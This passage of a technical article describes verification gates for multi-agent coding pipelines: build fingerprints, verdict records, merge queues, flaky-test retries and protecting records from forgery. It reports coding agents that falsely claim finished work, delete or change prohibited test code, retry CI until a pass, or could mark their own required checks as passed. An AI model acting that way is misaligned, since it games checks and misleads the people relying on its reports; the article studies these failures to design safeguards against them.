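If agent A had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, the fingerprint would still have changed, and task B would have waited for a test run that was almost certain to pass. The gate could avoid this by letting the agent decide which edits are harmless, but agents can misjudge them, as agent A did when it deleted the division. If agent A had only reworded the commit message, the source tree and fingerprint would have stayed the same, and task B could have started at once. A gate that compared commit hashes would have rerun the tests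 unnecessarily.

### When the same inputs give different builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate its output bit for bit. In practice, few container builds are. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile, the recipe for a container image. Only 56% of the repositories produced an image, and just 2.7% of those produced identical images when built twice. Changes to the build infrastructure helped, but 78.7% of the working Dockerfiles still produced differing images. Besides timestamps, the main causes were leftover caches and logs, documentation, and "floating" versions, where the Dockerfile names a package without fixing its version.

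Tests are rarely affected by a changed timestamp but might be affected by a changed package. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) compares rebuilt images with their historical versions and finds only four images in which every file was the same. Only 271 of 1,096 images kept all their packages at the same minor version, although in half the images fewer than 3% of packages differed at that level.

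If a recipe asks for the latest version of a package, the recipe's text and hash stay the same while the installed package changes, so two different builds can share a fingerprint. Pinning every package to a specific version solves most of this problem. A verifier also can't confirm where a package came from by rebuilding it and comparing digests, because the digests will probably differ even if nothing important has changed.

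The usual remedy is to build once, test the resulting file and pass on that same file. CircleCI's *Artifact Promotion* describes a service that moves a package to production without a rebuild after it has passed in staging. Some teams can't do this yet because they write settings such as server addresses into the package at build time, so each environment needs its own build. They would first have to change the program to read those settings when it starts.

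In the shop, agents B and C work from source code, so their gates should compare the fingerprint of the inputs. Task D delivers a finished package to customers, so its gate should also compare that package's digest with the digest of the package that passed.

### What Bazel includes in its cache keys

Build systems have long had to decide when an old result is still valid. Bazel, an open-source build system from Google, splits a build into small steps called actions, such as compiling one file. According to Bazel's *Remote Caching*, each action has inputs, a command line, environment variables and output names. Bazel hashes this description and looks the hash up in a cache that a team can share. If it finds a match, it downloads the stored output instead of running the action. A gate that reuses a test verdict relies on the same assumption, that a stored result is still valid when the description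 matches.

On the developer's own machine, Bazel keeps separate hashes for the command, the environment variables, and the input and output files. EngFlow's *The Many Caches of Bazel* (2024) explains that it skips an action only if all of them match. The key for the shared cache has parts that correspond closely to the shop's fingerprint. According to VirtusLab's *How Remote Cache Keys Work*, the key includes a digest of the input files, a digest of the command with its arguments and environment variables, and a platform field. Tools count as input files if the project declares them, so a different compiler normally changes the key.

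Bazel's documentation also lists known problems caused by keys that cover too little or too much. Bazel doesn't track tools outside the project's workspace. If an action uses a compiler from `/usr/bin/`, two developers with different compilers get the same key, and one of them wrongly receives the other's output. In a gate, the same omission would let a verdict reached with one version of Node count for another.

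The environment variable `$PATH`, which lists the folders where a computer looks for programs, causes the opposite problem. If it is part of the key, two developers with different folder lists can't share results and end up repeating each other's work, even when the difference doesn't affect the build.

A third problem arises when someone edits an input file during a build, because Bazel may then store an invalid result. Similarly, if an agent keeps editing while its tests run, the test results can apply to neither the old version nor the new one. Running the tests on a separate copy of the code prevents this.

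Bazel can also avoid repeating work after a harmless edit. In an example from VirtusLab's *What Makes a Cache Hit*, a developer changes only a comment in a C file. Bazel compiles the file again, but the output has the same digest as before, so it reuses the result of the next step. A verifier could similarly rebuild after every edit but rerun the tests only if the built file has changed, provided the build is reproducible.

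### How much of the source to cover

In a large project, if the hash covers the entire source tree, any edit invalidates every earlier verdict. A change to the shop's email templates would block a task that only needs the payment function. Hashing only the payment module avoids this, but then the hash doesn't change when someone edits a currency library that the module imports.

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, propose a middle course, which is to hash a module together with everything it imports, directly or indirectly. Let $h(m)$ be the hash of module $m$'s own files and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ the modules it imports. Then the combined hash is

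$$\hat{h}(m) = H\big(h(m) \,\|\, \hat{h}(d_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, \hat{h}(d_k)\big)$$

Each module's hash includes the hashes of the modules it imports, so a change to one module also changes the hash of every module that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Modules that import each other in a circle share one hash. In the shop, the checkout service imports the payment function, so any later repair of that function also makes the verdict on the checkout stale. The verifier then reruns the purchase test automatically.

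Tiwari and colleagues simulated edits to four randomly chosen modules in each of five open-source projects, with one verdict per module. If the whole repository were hashed, a verifier would have to renew every verdict after each edit. The table shows the share it would have to renew under the two narrower methods.

| Project | Modules | Module and its imports | Module only | Necessary reruns missed by "module only" |
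|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |

The savings depend heavily on the project. Most of FastAPI's modules are documentation examples that import one central package, so a random edit usually affects little else, but an edit to that package would affect 177 of the 195 modules.

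The middle method misses no necessary reruns in this simulation, but only because the researchers used the same map of imports to decide which reruns were necessary. Their program finds imports in most languages by searching for text patterns, so it can miss a module that the code loads at runtime. The researchers acknowledge that a missed import would cause the method to accept a stale verdict. The method also leaves out compilers and installed packages, which the fingerprint has to cover separately.

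For a project whose tests take a few minutes, hashing everything is probably the better choice. An unnecessary rerun takes only those few minutes, while agents B and C can end up working on faulty code if they rely on a stale verdict. Narrower hashes are worth the risk when tests take hours or many agents commit at once.

Comparing fingerprints can also avoid redundant test runs. *Relic* (2026) describes a run in which an agent system made one commit in 336 steps and ran CI on it 73 times without a pass. An orchestrator that compared fingerprints would have detected that there was nothing new to test. Another CI run could help only if the tests gave inconsistent results.

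### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Even a fresh verdict covers only one agent's version, and other agents may be changing the same project. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* of two agents working on a price service. The first agent adds a cache, which keeps recently used prices in memory, and changes the existing update function to delete the cached price whenever it updates one. The second agent, which can't see this work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Both changes pass their tests. After the merge, someone uses the new function to lower a price from 100 to 80, but the service still returns 100 from the cache.

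Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict, because it reports one only when it can't combine the text. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) separates such textual conflicts from build conflicts, in which the merged code doesn't compile, and semantic conflicts, in which it compiles but behaves wrongly. Only a test of the combined code can reliably expose semantic conflicts. The test suite must also include such a test, which here would read a price, change it in bulk and read it again.

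There are only poor estimates of how often changes fail only when combined. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of related changes that Django's developers had reviewed and merged, and had agents redo both changes in each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs produced a failure that appeared only when the changes were combined. The researchers then constructed tasks in which one change altered a Django function that an agent was about to use, for example by renaming it. In these tasks, 105 of 108 runs failed after the merge. Review had probably removed most such clashes from the first set of changes, and the constructed tasks contained a clash by design, so the rate for agents working in parallel on unreviewed code could be almost anywhere in between.

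Agents did much better when given a short, accurate description of the other change, avoiding the failure in 89 of the 108 constructed runs. But that description covered a finished change, and an agent working in parallel would usually have only a plan or a half-finished version to describe.

The study also shows how a gate can attribute a failure to the wrong cause. Xia and colleagues first tested each change alone with only its own tests, but tested the combination with both sets. Some changes that seemed to clash had broken the other task's test by themselves. The apparent clashes almost vanished once the researchers ran the same tests every time and discarded the agents' edits to test files. When a combined build fails, the verifier should therefore run the failing test on each change alone before anyone looks for an interaction.

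Agents B and C work at the same time in the shop, so task D can't start just because each agent's changes passed separately. The verifier has to merge both changes, compute the merged build's fingerprint and test that build.

### GitHub's rules for required checks

GitHub lets a project block merges into a branch until certain checks pass. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* states that these checks must pass on the latest commit, so passes on earlier commits don't count. This rule alone would catch agent A's late edit. GitHub also creates a trial merge commit for the branch, and if that commit has a check result, it is the one that must pass.

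"Pass" is broader here than in the required-test list, because GitHub also accepts checks with the status "skipped" or "neutral". If a condition in the configuration skips a job, GitHub reports the job as successful. A job that depends on a failed one is also skipped, and may not block the merge. But if a filter skips an entire workflow, its checks remain pending and block the merge.

A GitHub setting controls whether a branch must also contain the latest version of main before it can merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* calls the option that requires this strict and the other loose. Under the strict rule, the checks run on the branch combined with the current main. Under the loose rule, they can pass on an outdated base and then fail after the merge. The strict rule needs more test runs because every merge makes all other open branches outdated. GitHub initially always enforced it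 for required checks, but GitHub (2016) made it optional, explaining that it catches incompatible changes that merge without conflicts but that the extra runs burdened busy teams.

If a branch is up to date and has passed its checks, GitHub makes an exception and lets a developer merge it locally and push the result without running checks on the new merge commit. The branch already includes everything in main, so an ordinary merge creates a new commit hash but leaves every file, and therefore the source-tree hash, unchanged.

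Human approval can become stale as well. When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the changes at that point. A project can set GitHub to withdraw the approval if the changes later differ, for example because the agent pushed another commit.

### Merge queues

A merge queue gives the same protection as the strict rule without requiring anyone to update branches by hand. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the steps, which would work like this for the two changes to the price service:

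1. The cache change has passed its own checks and joins the queue. GitHub creates a temporary branch with the latest main plus the cache change, and CI tests it.
2. The bulk-update change joins behind it. GitHub creates a second temporary branch with main, the cache change and the bulk update, and CI tests that at the same time.
3. The first branch passes, so GitHub merges the cache change into main.
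4. The second branch fails because the service returns an old price. GitHub removes the bulk update from the queue, and main never contains the fault.

If the cache change had failed instead, GitHub would have removed it, rebuilt the second branch without it and tested the bulk update again. Each temporary branch has its own commit hash, different from the pull request's, so the test result applies to the combined changes. The project must set up its CI to run on these branches, or the queue never receives the required result and the merge fails.

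A project can let changes that failed their checks join a group as long as the last change in the group passes, but this weakens the guarantee for individual changes. The final pass covers the group's combined code, so the main branch is as well tested as before. However, an orchestrator that starts a task from an earlier commit in the group could be using a version that failed.

Merge queues test combinations in parallel because testing them one at a time is too slow for large projects. Jungwirth, Gruber and Fraser (2025), in *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization*, describe a BMW driving-software project in which a test run takes 60 minutes on average. Sequential testing would allow 24 merges a day, while about 400 changes are waiting. In parallel testing, each run includes the changes ahead in the queue, on the assumption that they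 will pass. When one fails, the queue cancels and restarts every test run that included it. Jungwirth and colleagues reduce these restarts by predicting which changes will fail and postponing them until night. A wrong prediction only delays a change, because every change still has to pass before it merges.

An orchestrator can use the queue's result directly. Once GitHub has merged task A, agent B should start from the exact commit that passed in the queue. If main changes while agent B is working, task A's result still holds for the commit agent B started from, but agent B's change needs testing against the new main before any dependent tasks can start.

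## The verdict record and the rule that unblocks the next task

A verifier that compares test lists and build fingerprints produces a result for one exact set of tests on one exact build. A verdict record stores that result with a description of what the verifier tested, so that the orchestrator can look it up when deciding whether to start a dependent task. A short release rule then compares the record with the build the next agent would receive.

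### What the record contains

For task A in the shop, the record could have seven fields. The hashes are again invented.

| Field | Task A's record | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A: payment function takes cents | A pass that belongs to another task |
| Required-test list | Five tests, list hash c41b | A later change to the list or its tests |
| Build fingerprint | 7f19 | An edit after the test run |
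| Result per test | Five passed | A summary that hides a skipped test |
| Verifier | The shop's CI service | A record that agent A wrote itself |
| Time | 14:02 | A result that has expired, such as a vulnerability scan |
| Log | The commands and their full output | A verdict that nobody can investigate |

The record doesn't need a "pass" field, because the orchestrator can work out the verdict from the test results. The verdict is a pass if every required test passed, and a fail if any of them ran and failed. If none failed but at least one produced no result, the verdict is unresolved.

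The hosting company Vercel teaches a simpler version in *Package the proof*, a tutorial on agent pipelines. It compares the statement "all tests pass" to a receipt that shows only the word "paid". Its builder agent has to record each command, exit code and useful output, because some test commands exit with code 0 even when they find no tests. The agent must also list every departure from the specification and enter an empty list if there are none, since a missing field could mean that it never considered the question. For the same reason, a verdict record should explicitly say "did not run" for a skipped test. The builder agent fills in Vercel's record itself, so the record is still a completion claim, although a much more useful one for the verifier that inspects the work next.

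A complete record can also describe work that is wrong. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of coding agents, scores the workflow separately from the repair. The best team, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, completed the workflow, including sign-offs and test records, in 78.4% of 250 runs but fixed the issue in only 35.2%. So in at least 43% of runs, the team completed the workflow without fixing the issue, and an orchestrator that checked only whether a record existed would have released the dependent tasks.

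### The release rule

The orchestrator applies the rule to a task and to the build from which that task would start:

```
may_start(task, build):
    F = fingerprint(build)
    for each task U that task depends on:
        R = current required-test list of U
        records = records for U with list hash(R) and fingerprint F,
                  from an authorized verifier and not withdrawn
        if no record shows that every test in R passed:  return false
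        if any record shows that a test in R failed:     return false
    return true
```

The rule is fail-closed, so a missing record blocks the next task, just as a failed test does. The orchestrator should also keep the task blocked if the rule itself crashes or cannot reach the stored records. By contrast, Claude Code's TaskCompleted hook lets completion go ahead when the hook's script cannot start.

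The fingerprint comes from the build that the next agent will receive, so the orchestrator never has to ask agent A which version it tested. For task D, that build is the merge of the work on tasks A, B and C, so the required tests for all three tasks must pass on it.

If the shop's developers add a sixth required test after task A has passed, the hash of the list changes and the old record no longer matches. Any task that has not started yet then waits for a new run. Correcting a spelling mistake in a test has the same effect, which is annoying but requires only one more run.

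### From a stale record to a pass

In the earlier example, agent A's first commit passed all five tests as build 7f19. It then deleted the line that divides cents by 100 and handed over build 03bc. From there, the records might develop like this:

| Time | Build handed over | Records on that build | Tasks B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | 03bc | None, only a stale pass on 7f19 | Blocked |
| 14:10 | 03bc | Fail: 2000 charges 2,000 dollars | Blocked |
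| 14:31 | 5ac8 | Unresolved: charge test could not reach the bank | Blocked |
| 14:52 | 5ac8 | Unresolved, then a pass on all five tests | Start |

Agent A's repair, build 5ac8, restores the division and adds a comment explaining it. Without the comment, the files would have been identical to those in the first commit, the fingerprint would have returned to 7f19, and the first record would have released tasks B and C without another run.

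The tasks stay blocked for three reasons, and each calls for a different response. For the stale record, the verifier only has to run the tests. The failure goes back to agent A with the log. The unresolved run should go to whoever maintains the test server, because an agent asked to fix an unreachable server might well replace it with a mock. The orchestrator can choose the right response only if the record shows which of these reasons applies.

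### A runtime that withholds completion

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a working system with a similar rule. A worker agent claims that its task is done and submits the evidence, and a verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier has read-only access. If it could quietly repair a failed patch and then approve it, readers of the log could no longer tell checking from repair.

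The verifier accepts a claim only if eleven conditions all hold. Among other things, verification must have run, the evidence must be strong enough, the task must have a clear owner, and nobody may have vetoed it. The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Meaning | Work counts as complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every condition holds | Yes |
| Blocked | A condition does not hold, but the agents can still recover | No |
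| Failed | The work cannot safely continue within its present scope | No |
| Skipped | Verification did not release the work, and the system has not yet decided what happens next | No |

A blocked task can return to the verifier only after the system has recorded who will repair it and what they will do next.

Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) ended in success. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that almost nothing about real work can be learned from this rate, because nearly all the events came from tests, drills and other non-production sessions, and 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting. Only 17 events were production work, of which the verifier accepted nine and blocked eight. The stored reason for the blocks is too general to show whether they were justified. All four production tasks that finished had gone through verification, so there is no sign that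 agents bypassed the gate, but four tasks is a very small sample. Nguyen and Tran also ran no comparison without a gate. Their case study shows that a fail-closed gate can operate and leave a record that people can inspect, but not whether it prevents faulty work.

They also tested a second checker that made predictions but could not block anything. It predicted 518 blocks and was right about two of them. Another measure shows 98.58% agreement with the outcome, but it covers only 1,548 of the 2,044 cases and apparently leaves out most of the mistaken blocks. None of the 1,526 cases the checker marked safe was a false success, but the data include so few bad cases that this is weak evidence it would catch one. Under a fail-closed rule, the checker would have stopped work needlessly hundreds of times. Nguyen and Tran keep it advisory, and a new check in any pipeline should probably start out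 that way.

### Why a pass rate is not a verdict

In the unresolved run on build 5ac8, four of task A's five tests passed. A gate with a threshold of 80% would have released tasks B and C, although the missing test was the only one that could show whether the function took cents.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan et al., 2026) measured how far an agent's test pass rate can differ from the share of assignments it completes. Agents worked on 101 development assignments in 101 real projects. Each agent received a brief handoff and had to find the remaining requirements by searching workplace records and asking 26 simulated colleagues. Private tests then checked the result. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

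An assignment counts as complete only if all of its tests pass, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, which also gives the separate results:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The assignments had many places where a fault could occur, because the reference solution added almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average.

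Missing information explains only part of the gap. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed almost 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments. If assignments consisted of five or six independent parts, that improvement would have raised the share completed from about 8% to 27%. Since the share did not change, the remaining failures must have been spread over nearly every assignment. An orchestrator tracking the pass rate would have recorded a large improvement, even though it had no additional finished work to build on.

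Opus 5.5's handoff notes had the same problem. It reported 826 requirements as done, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Cornelißen also reports that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly prohibited it. These figures come from a simulation in which a language model played the colleagues, and the detailed analysis covers only Opus 5.5, so the rates could be quite different in a real company.

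There is a similar gap in payment code. When the payment company Stripe tested coding agents on real payment integrations, they averaged 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

Some agents can meet an all-or-nothing criterion. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on 56 simulated days of office work and counts a day as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The ban on certain actions would be worth copying in the shop, where a required test could confirm that agent A's code never charges a real card.

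### Timeouts and skipped jobs

A test that exceeds its time limit produces no result, so the verdict is unresolved. The machine may have been slow, or agent A may have written a loop that never ends. The verifier can often tell which by running the test on the old code on the same machine. If the old code finishes in seconds and the new code times out again, the verifier can record a failure and send the task back to agent A.

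A verifier can crash without leaving a record. The release rule then keeps task B blocked, which is safe, but nobody may notice for days, so the orchestrator needs a deadline after which it alerts a person that the record is missing.

Skipped jobs are more dangerous because a CI service may report them as successful, as GitHub sometimes does. An orchestrator that copied that status would record a pass for a test that never ran.

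A final job that summarizes all the others can solve this only if the project configures it to run whatever happens and to fail unless every required job succeeded. Otherwise, GitHub skips the summary job when one of the others fails, and doesn't report the skip as a failure. It is safer to fill the record from the test runner's results file. A skipped job produces no such file, so its tests are missing from the set that passed.

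The CI provider CircleCI once planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successful. It announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would not report them, partly because reporting them as successful would let teams bypass a required check by skipping it.

### Flaky tests and "retry until green"

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same build, and even a carefully built suite has a few. In La and colleagues' game benchmark, 10 of 11,307 results changed on regrading. At that rate, a project with 500 tests would see at least one result change in about 36% of repeat runs, if the changes were independent. Developers therefore often let CI repeat a failed test until it passes, which they call "retry until green".

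This is harmless only if the test is at fault. A flaky result can also come from a real fault in the product. Suppose agent A's payment function charges a customer twice when two identical requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. The test for repeated requests has to hit that moment, so it catches the fault in 70% of runs and misses it in 30%. If $q$ is the chance that a faulty build passes one run, the chance that it passes at least one of $k$ runs is

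$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.3$, this is 30% for one run, 66% for three and 97% for ten.

Suppose the verifier tests 1,000 builds, of which 200 have this fault. Each of the 800 correct builds passes a given run 95% of the time, and repeated runs are independent.

| Policy | Correct builds that pass | Faulty builds that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
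| Retry until green, up to 3 runs | 800 | 131 | 14.1% |
| Retry until green, up to 5 runs | 800 | 166 | 17.2% |
| Retry until green, up to 10 runs | 800 | 194 | 19.5% |
| Three runs, at least two must pass | 794 | 43 | 5.2% |
| Three runs, all must pass | 686 | 5 | 0.8% |

Allowing up to three runs passes 40 more correct builds than a single run, but also 71 more faulty ones. With ten runs, 19.5% of the passing builds are faulty, compared with 20% of all builds before any test, so the test is almost useless. Requiring two passes out of three accepts more correct builds and fewer faulty ones than a single run.

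An agent may retry far more than ten times. *Relic* describes a run with 73 CI attempts. Over that many attempts, even a fault that the test catches 95% of the time would have about a 98% chance of passing at least once.

The last line of the loop in the release rule prevents this. If the rule checked only the latest record, agent A could keep requesting runs until one passed. With this line, a failure still blocks task B after a later pass on the same build. To clear the failure, someone other than agent A has to withdraw the failed record and give a reason, for example that the bank's server was restarting at the time. If a test is known to give inconsistent results, the developers can specify in the required-test list that the verifier runs it three times and how many runs must pass. They have to decide this before the runs, and the record should include all three results.

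### Withdrawing a pass after dependent tasks have started

Suppose the shop's developers discover at 16:00 that the bank's test server has been returning whatever amount the test expected, so the charge test would have passed with any payment function. By then, agents B and C have been working for an hour.

The developers should withdraw the record by adding a note with the reason, and keep the original so that they can later reconstruct why the tasks started. They also need to withdraw every other record that relied on the same server during that period, and the verifier, time and log fields let them find these. The orchestrator then has to know which tasks each record released, so it should save that link whenever it starts a task. What it does next depends on how far each task has got:

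| Dependent task | What the orchestrator does |
|---|---|
| Not started | Nothing, because the release rule already blocks it |
| In progress | Pauses the agent and keeps its work |
| Completed | Suspends its record and blocks the tasks that depend on it |
| In use by customers | Alerts a person, who decides whether to roll it back |

If the charge test passes when the verifier reruns it on a working server, agents B and C can continue from where they stopped. If it fails, agent A repairs the function, and B and C have to look for code that relied on the fault. Pausing them early limits how much of that code they write.

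In Nguyen and Tran's system, a human operator decides what to roll back. The system queues a case for the operator when a high-risk check fails or when someone shows that accepted work was invalid. Their data include no real rollback, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

### Protecting records from forgery

The release rule gives no protection if agent A can write the record. GitHub's *Status checks* states that anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it. A coding agent usually has write permission because it has to push its branch, and it could use the same credentials to mark its own required check as successful. Even without malice, an agent told to get a check to pass might find the command that sets the check's status and regard that as a solution.

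The basic protection is to give Agent A and the verifier separate credentials. Agent A should be able to push only to its own branch, and only the verifier should be able to write records. GitHub also lets a project specify which app must report a required check, so a status from any other source does not count.

The verifier can also sign each record with a private key. The orchestrator checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the record. The signature has to cover all the fields together, because otherwise agent A could copy the signature from a genuine pass and attach it to a different fingerprint.

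The signing key must not be on the machine that runs the tests, because the tests run agent A's code, which can read any file or setting it can access. The verifier should run the tests in an isolated container, then collect and sign the results outside the container.

Two existing standards cover much of this. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software, such as which tests it passed, and it identifies the software by its digest. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) focuses on how software is built. Its provenance attestation names the build service and the source code, and its third build level requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps. The shop could store its verdict records as in-toto attestations and use SLSA provenance to show that the package in task D came from the tested source.

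Neither standard determines whether the next task may start. *Resource-Optimized and Energy-Aware Agentic AI Framework Anchored on Blockchain* (Syed and Khan, 2026) compares them with its own design, AttestChain, and lists the release decision as external to both. In AttestChain, security agents sign their findings and store them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. A program on the ledger then allows or blocks the release. This may be useful when several companies share a pipeline and don't trust one another to keep the records. For a single company, a log that only the verifier can add to is probably enough.

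A signature also proves only who issued a finding. AttestChain's agents use a language model to interpret the evidence. If the model wrongly concludes that a payment function is safe, the signature on that conclusion will still be valid.

### Checking plans and schemas

Some tasks produce a plan or a data schema, so there is no program to test. Suppose the shop adds a task before task A, in which an agent designs the format of a payment request. A verifier can still check that the amount is a whole number, that its field is called `amount_cents`, and that the plan covers every service that sends these requests. The record then contains a hash of the document instead of the build fingerprint, and a list of checks instead of the tests.

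Elina's Maat compares each handoff with an "anchor", a versioned statement of what the workflow is allowed to do, such as price limits and required fields. It uses no language model, so the same handoff and settings always give the same verdict. In a demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount when the contract allows only 10%. The message has all the right fields and the arithmetic is correct, so a format check alone would pass it. Maat compares the discount with the contract and stops the handoff before another agent writes the invoice.

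Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. Of Maat's 35 false alarms, 22 occurred because it carried over state from earlier trials, which made its checks stricter, and then overlooked source information the agents had supplied. Another eight came from treating a legitimate empty answer, such as "no known allergies", as missing data. In four more, Maat compared a correct refusal of an insurance claim with the amount due on a valid one. Elina's original scoring counted some of these false alarms as successes, and after a later audit, Elina withdrew the claim that Maat had improved all six workflows. A gate in the shop should therefore include the anchor's version in the record, so that correcting a faulty rule also invalidates the verdicts based on it. Elina recommends starting a new anchor in a mode that logs problems without stopping the work.

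The record should list every check that ran, just as it lists every test, because the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the work is correct. A check may also raise no alarm because it reads the wrong field or because an earlier stop kept it from running.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system in which a planning agent divides a job into subtasks and writes checks for each one. Python checks cover whatever a program can decide, such as the type of a value. For questions of meaning, such as whether a summary includes the main point, the planner writes instructions for a verifier model. A subtask passes only if it passes every check. If one fails, the agent working on the subtask receives an explanation of the failure and tries again, up to three times by default. If the subtask still fails, the planner writes a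 new plan, for at most five rounds.

The success rates below are for a set of difficult programming tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini doing the work.

| System | Without a new plan after failure | With new plans |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, general verifier | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Planner and workers, checks written for each subtask | 31.1% | 40.5% |

The planner scored 28.4% both without a verifier and with the general verifier, which had only the subtask's instructions to judge by, so the general verifier added nothing. The specific checks helped a little by themselves and much more when the planner could use the failures to revise the plan. GPT-4.1 working alone reached 36.5%, so most of VERIMAP's advantage over the other teams came from recovering the performance they lost by working as teams.

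With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VERIMAP did badly on questions that required searching a collection of documents. It answered 64.6% correctly, compared with 79.0% for the team with a general verifier and 84.4% for Sonnet alone. Xu and colleagues found that the checks for these questions were almost all natural-language instructions, with only one Python check for every four tasks. They suggest that when a model already answers such questions well, writing a good plan can be harder than answering directly. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current planner may well write better checks. It could still build the same misunderstanding into both the plan and its checks. For example, if it wrongly believes that the bank expects dollars, a schema that sends dollars will pass.

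## Who should do the checking, and what a pass leaves unproved

A check can miss a fault because whoever wrote the check made the same mistake as whoever wrote the code, so the choice of verifier affects which faults can get through.

| Who checks task A | Mistakes it may share with agent A |
|---|---|
| Agent A itself | Its misreading of the task, its false assumptions, and anything it did not think of |
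| A program that reruns fixed tests | Any mistake already in the tests, so many if agent A wrote them |
| A separate agent that writes new tests | Gaps in the specification, misleading documentation, and weaknesses that models have in common |
| A person | Gaps in the specification, and agent A's reasoning if the person reads its explanation first |

Asking an agent to recheck its own work does little to catch what it missed. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a second pass in the same context uses the same selection of evidence. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that about half of the solutions that passed agents' own checks were wrong. A separate reviewer should start from the acceptance criteria and the code, and test each claim without defending the work.

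### Rerunning the author's checks

Sometimes rerunning the agent's own checks is enough to catch a missed requirement. Vitaly D., in *My AI Agent Said 'Done.' It Skipped an Entire Acceptance Criterion*, describes a failure in Signum, his open-source plugin for Claude Code. An agent had ten acceptance criteria to meet, one of which was to rewrite the response format of an existing endpoint. It never edited the file that needed the change. Its check for that criterion only searched the file for the word `freshness_ms`, and the search found nothing. The agent reported success anyway, and the orchestrator read that status and moved on.

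The pipeline also had three reviewer models and tests that the agent could not see. Vitaly D. argues that more reviewers would not have solved the problem, because reviewers look at the code that exists and not at the code that should exist.

Instead, he added a program that runs as soon as the agent finishes. It reruns the check for every criterion, compares the changed files with a snapshot from before the task, and writes a record that the agent cannot alter. The work can't proceed if any criterion with an automatic check lacks independent evidence.

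Rerunning a weak check doesn't make its evidence stronger. A search for `freshness_ms`, for example, would pass even if the term appeared only in a comment. For riskier changes, Signum therefore rejects a criterion whose only evidence is an exit code. If a criterion has no automatic check, Signum marks it unverified and won't approve the work automatically. Vitaly D. expects more false blocks, for instance from flaky checks, and accepts them in exchange for fewer false successes, but he gives no figures for either.

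### A verifier in a fresh context

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) measured what a separate agent adds by writing new tests. They used three small Python services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment lending. Each had a specification with ten requirements. The researchers wrote the first service, and models from two companies outside the comparison wrote the others. The study used 46 seeded faults, each a small edit that broke a correct program but left it passing a short list of visible tests.

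In five runs per service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program and its own tests. A second copy of the model, which could not see the builder's conversation, then wrote tests in two phases. It had only the specification in the first phase, but in the second it could also read the code and was given altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch. Sion and April also tried each phase alone, and repeated the two-phase version with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the verifier.

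| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults found | Tests that expected the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Fresh verifier, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Fresh verifier, with the code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Fresh verifier, both phases | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The two-phase verifier found 11 of the faults more often than the builder did, and the builder found one more often. The other 34 were ties. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven among 12 faults would have a probability of

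$$2 \times \frac{1 + 12}{2^{12}} \approx 0.006$$

The builder had usually written correct code where these 11 faults were seeded but had not tested it. For example, the payment code used idempotency keys, which let a payment service recognize a repeated request. The builder correctly tied each key to the user. A seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who signed in again and retried a payment could pay twice. Across ten attempts, the builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one, while the verifier's tests caught them in six.

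The fresh context may not explain all of the verifier's advantage. The verifier spent about 126,000 extra tokens per program, and the builder was given no altered programs to improve its tests with. The advantage also varied by service. On the equipment loan service, the builder and verifier found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

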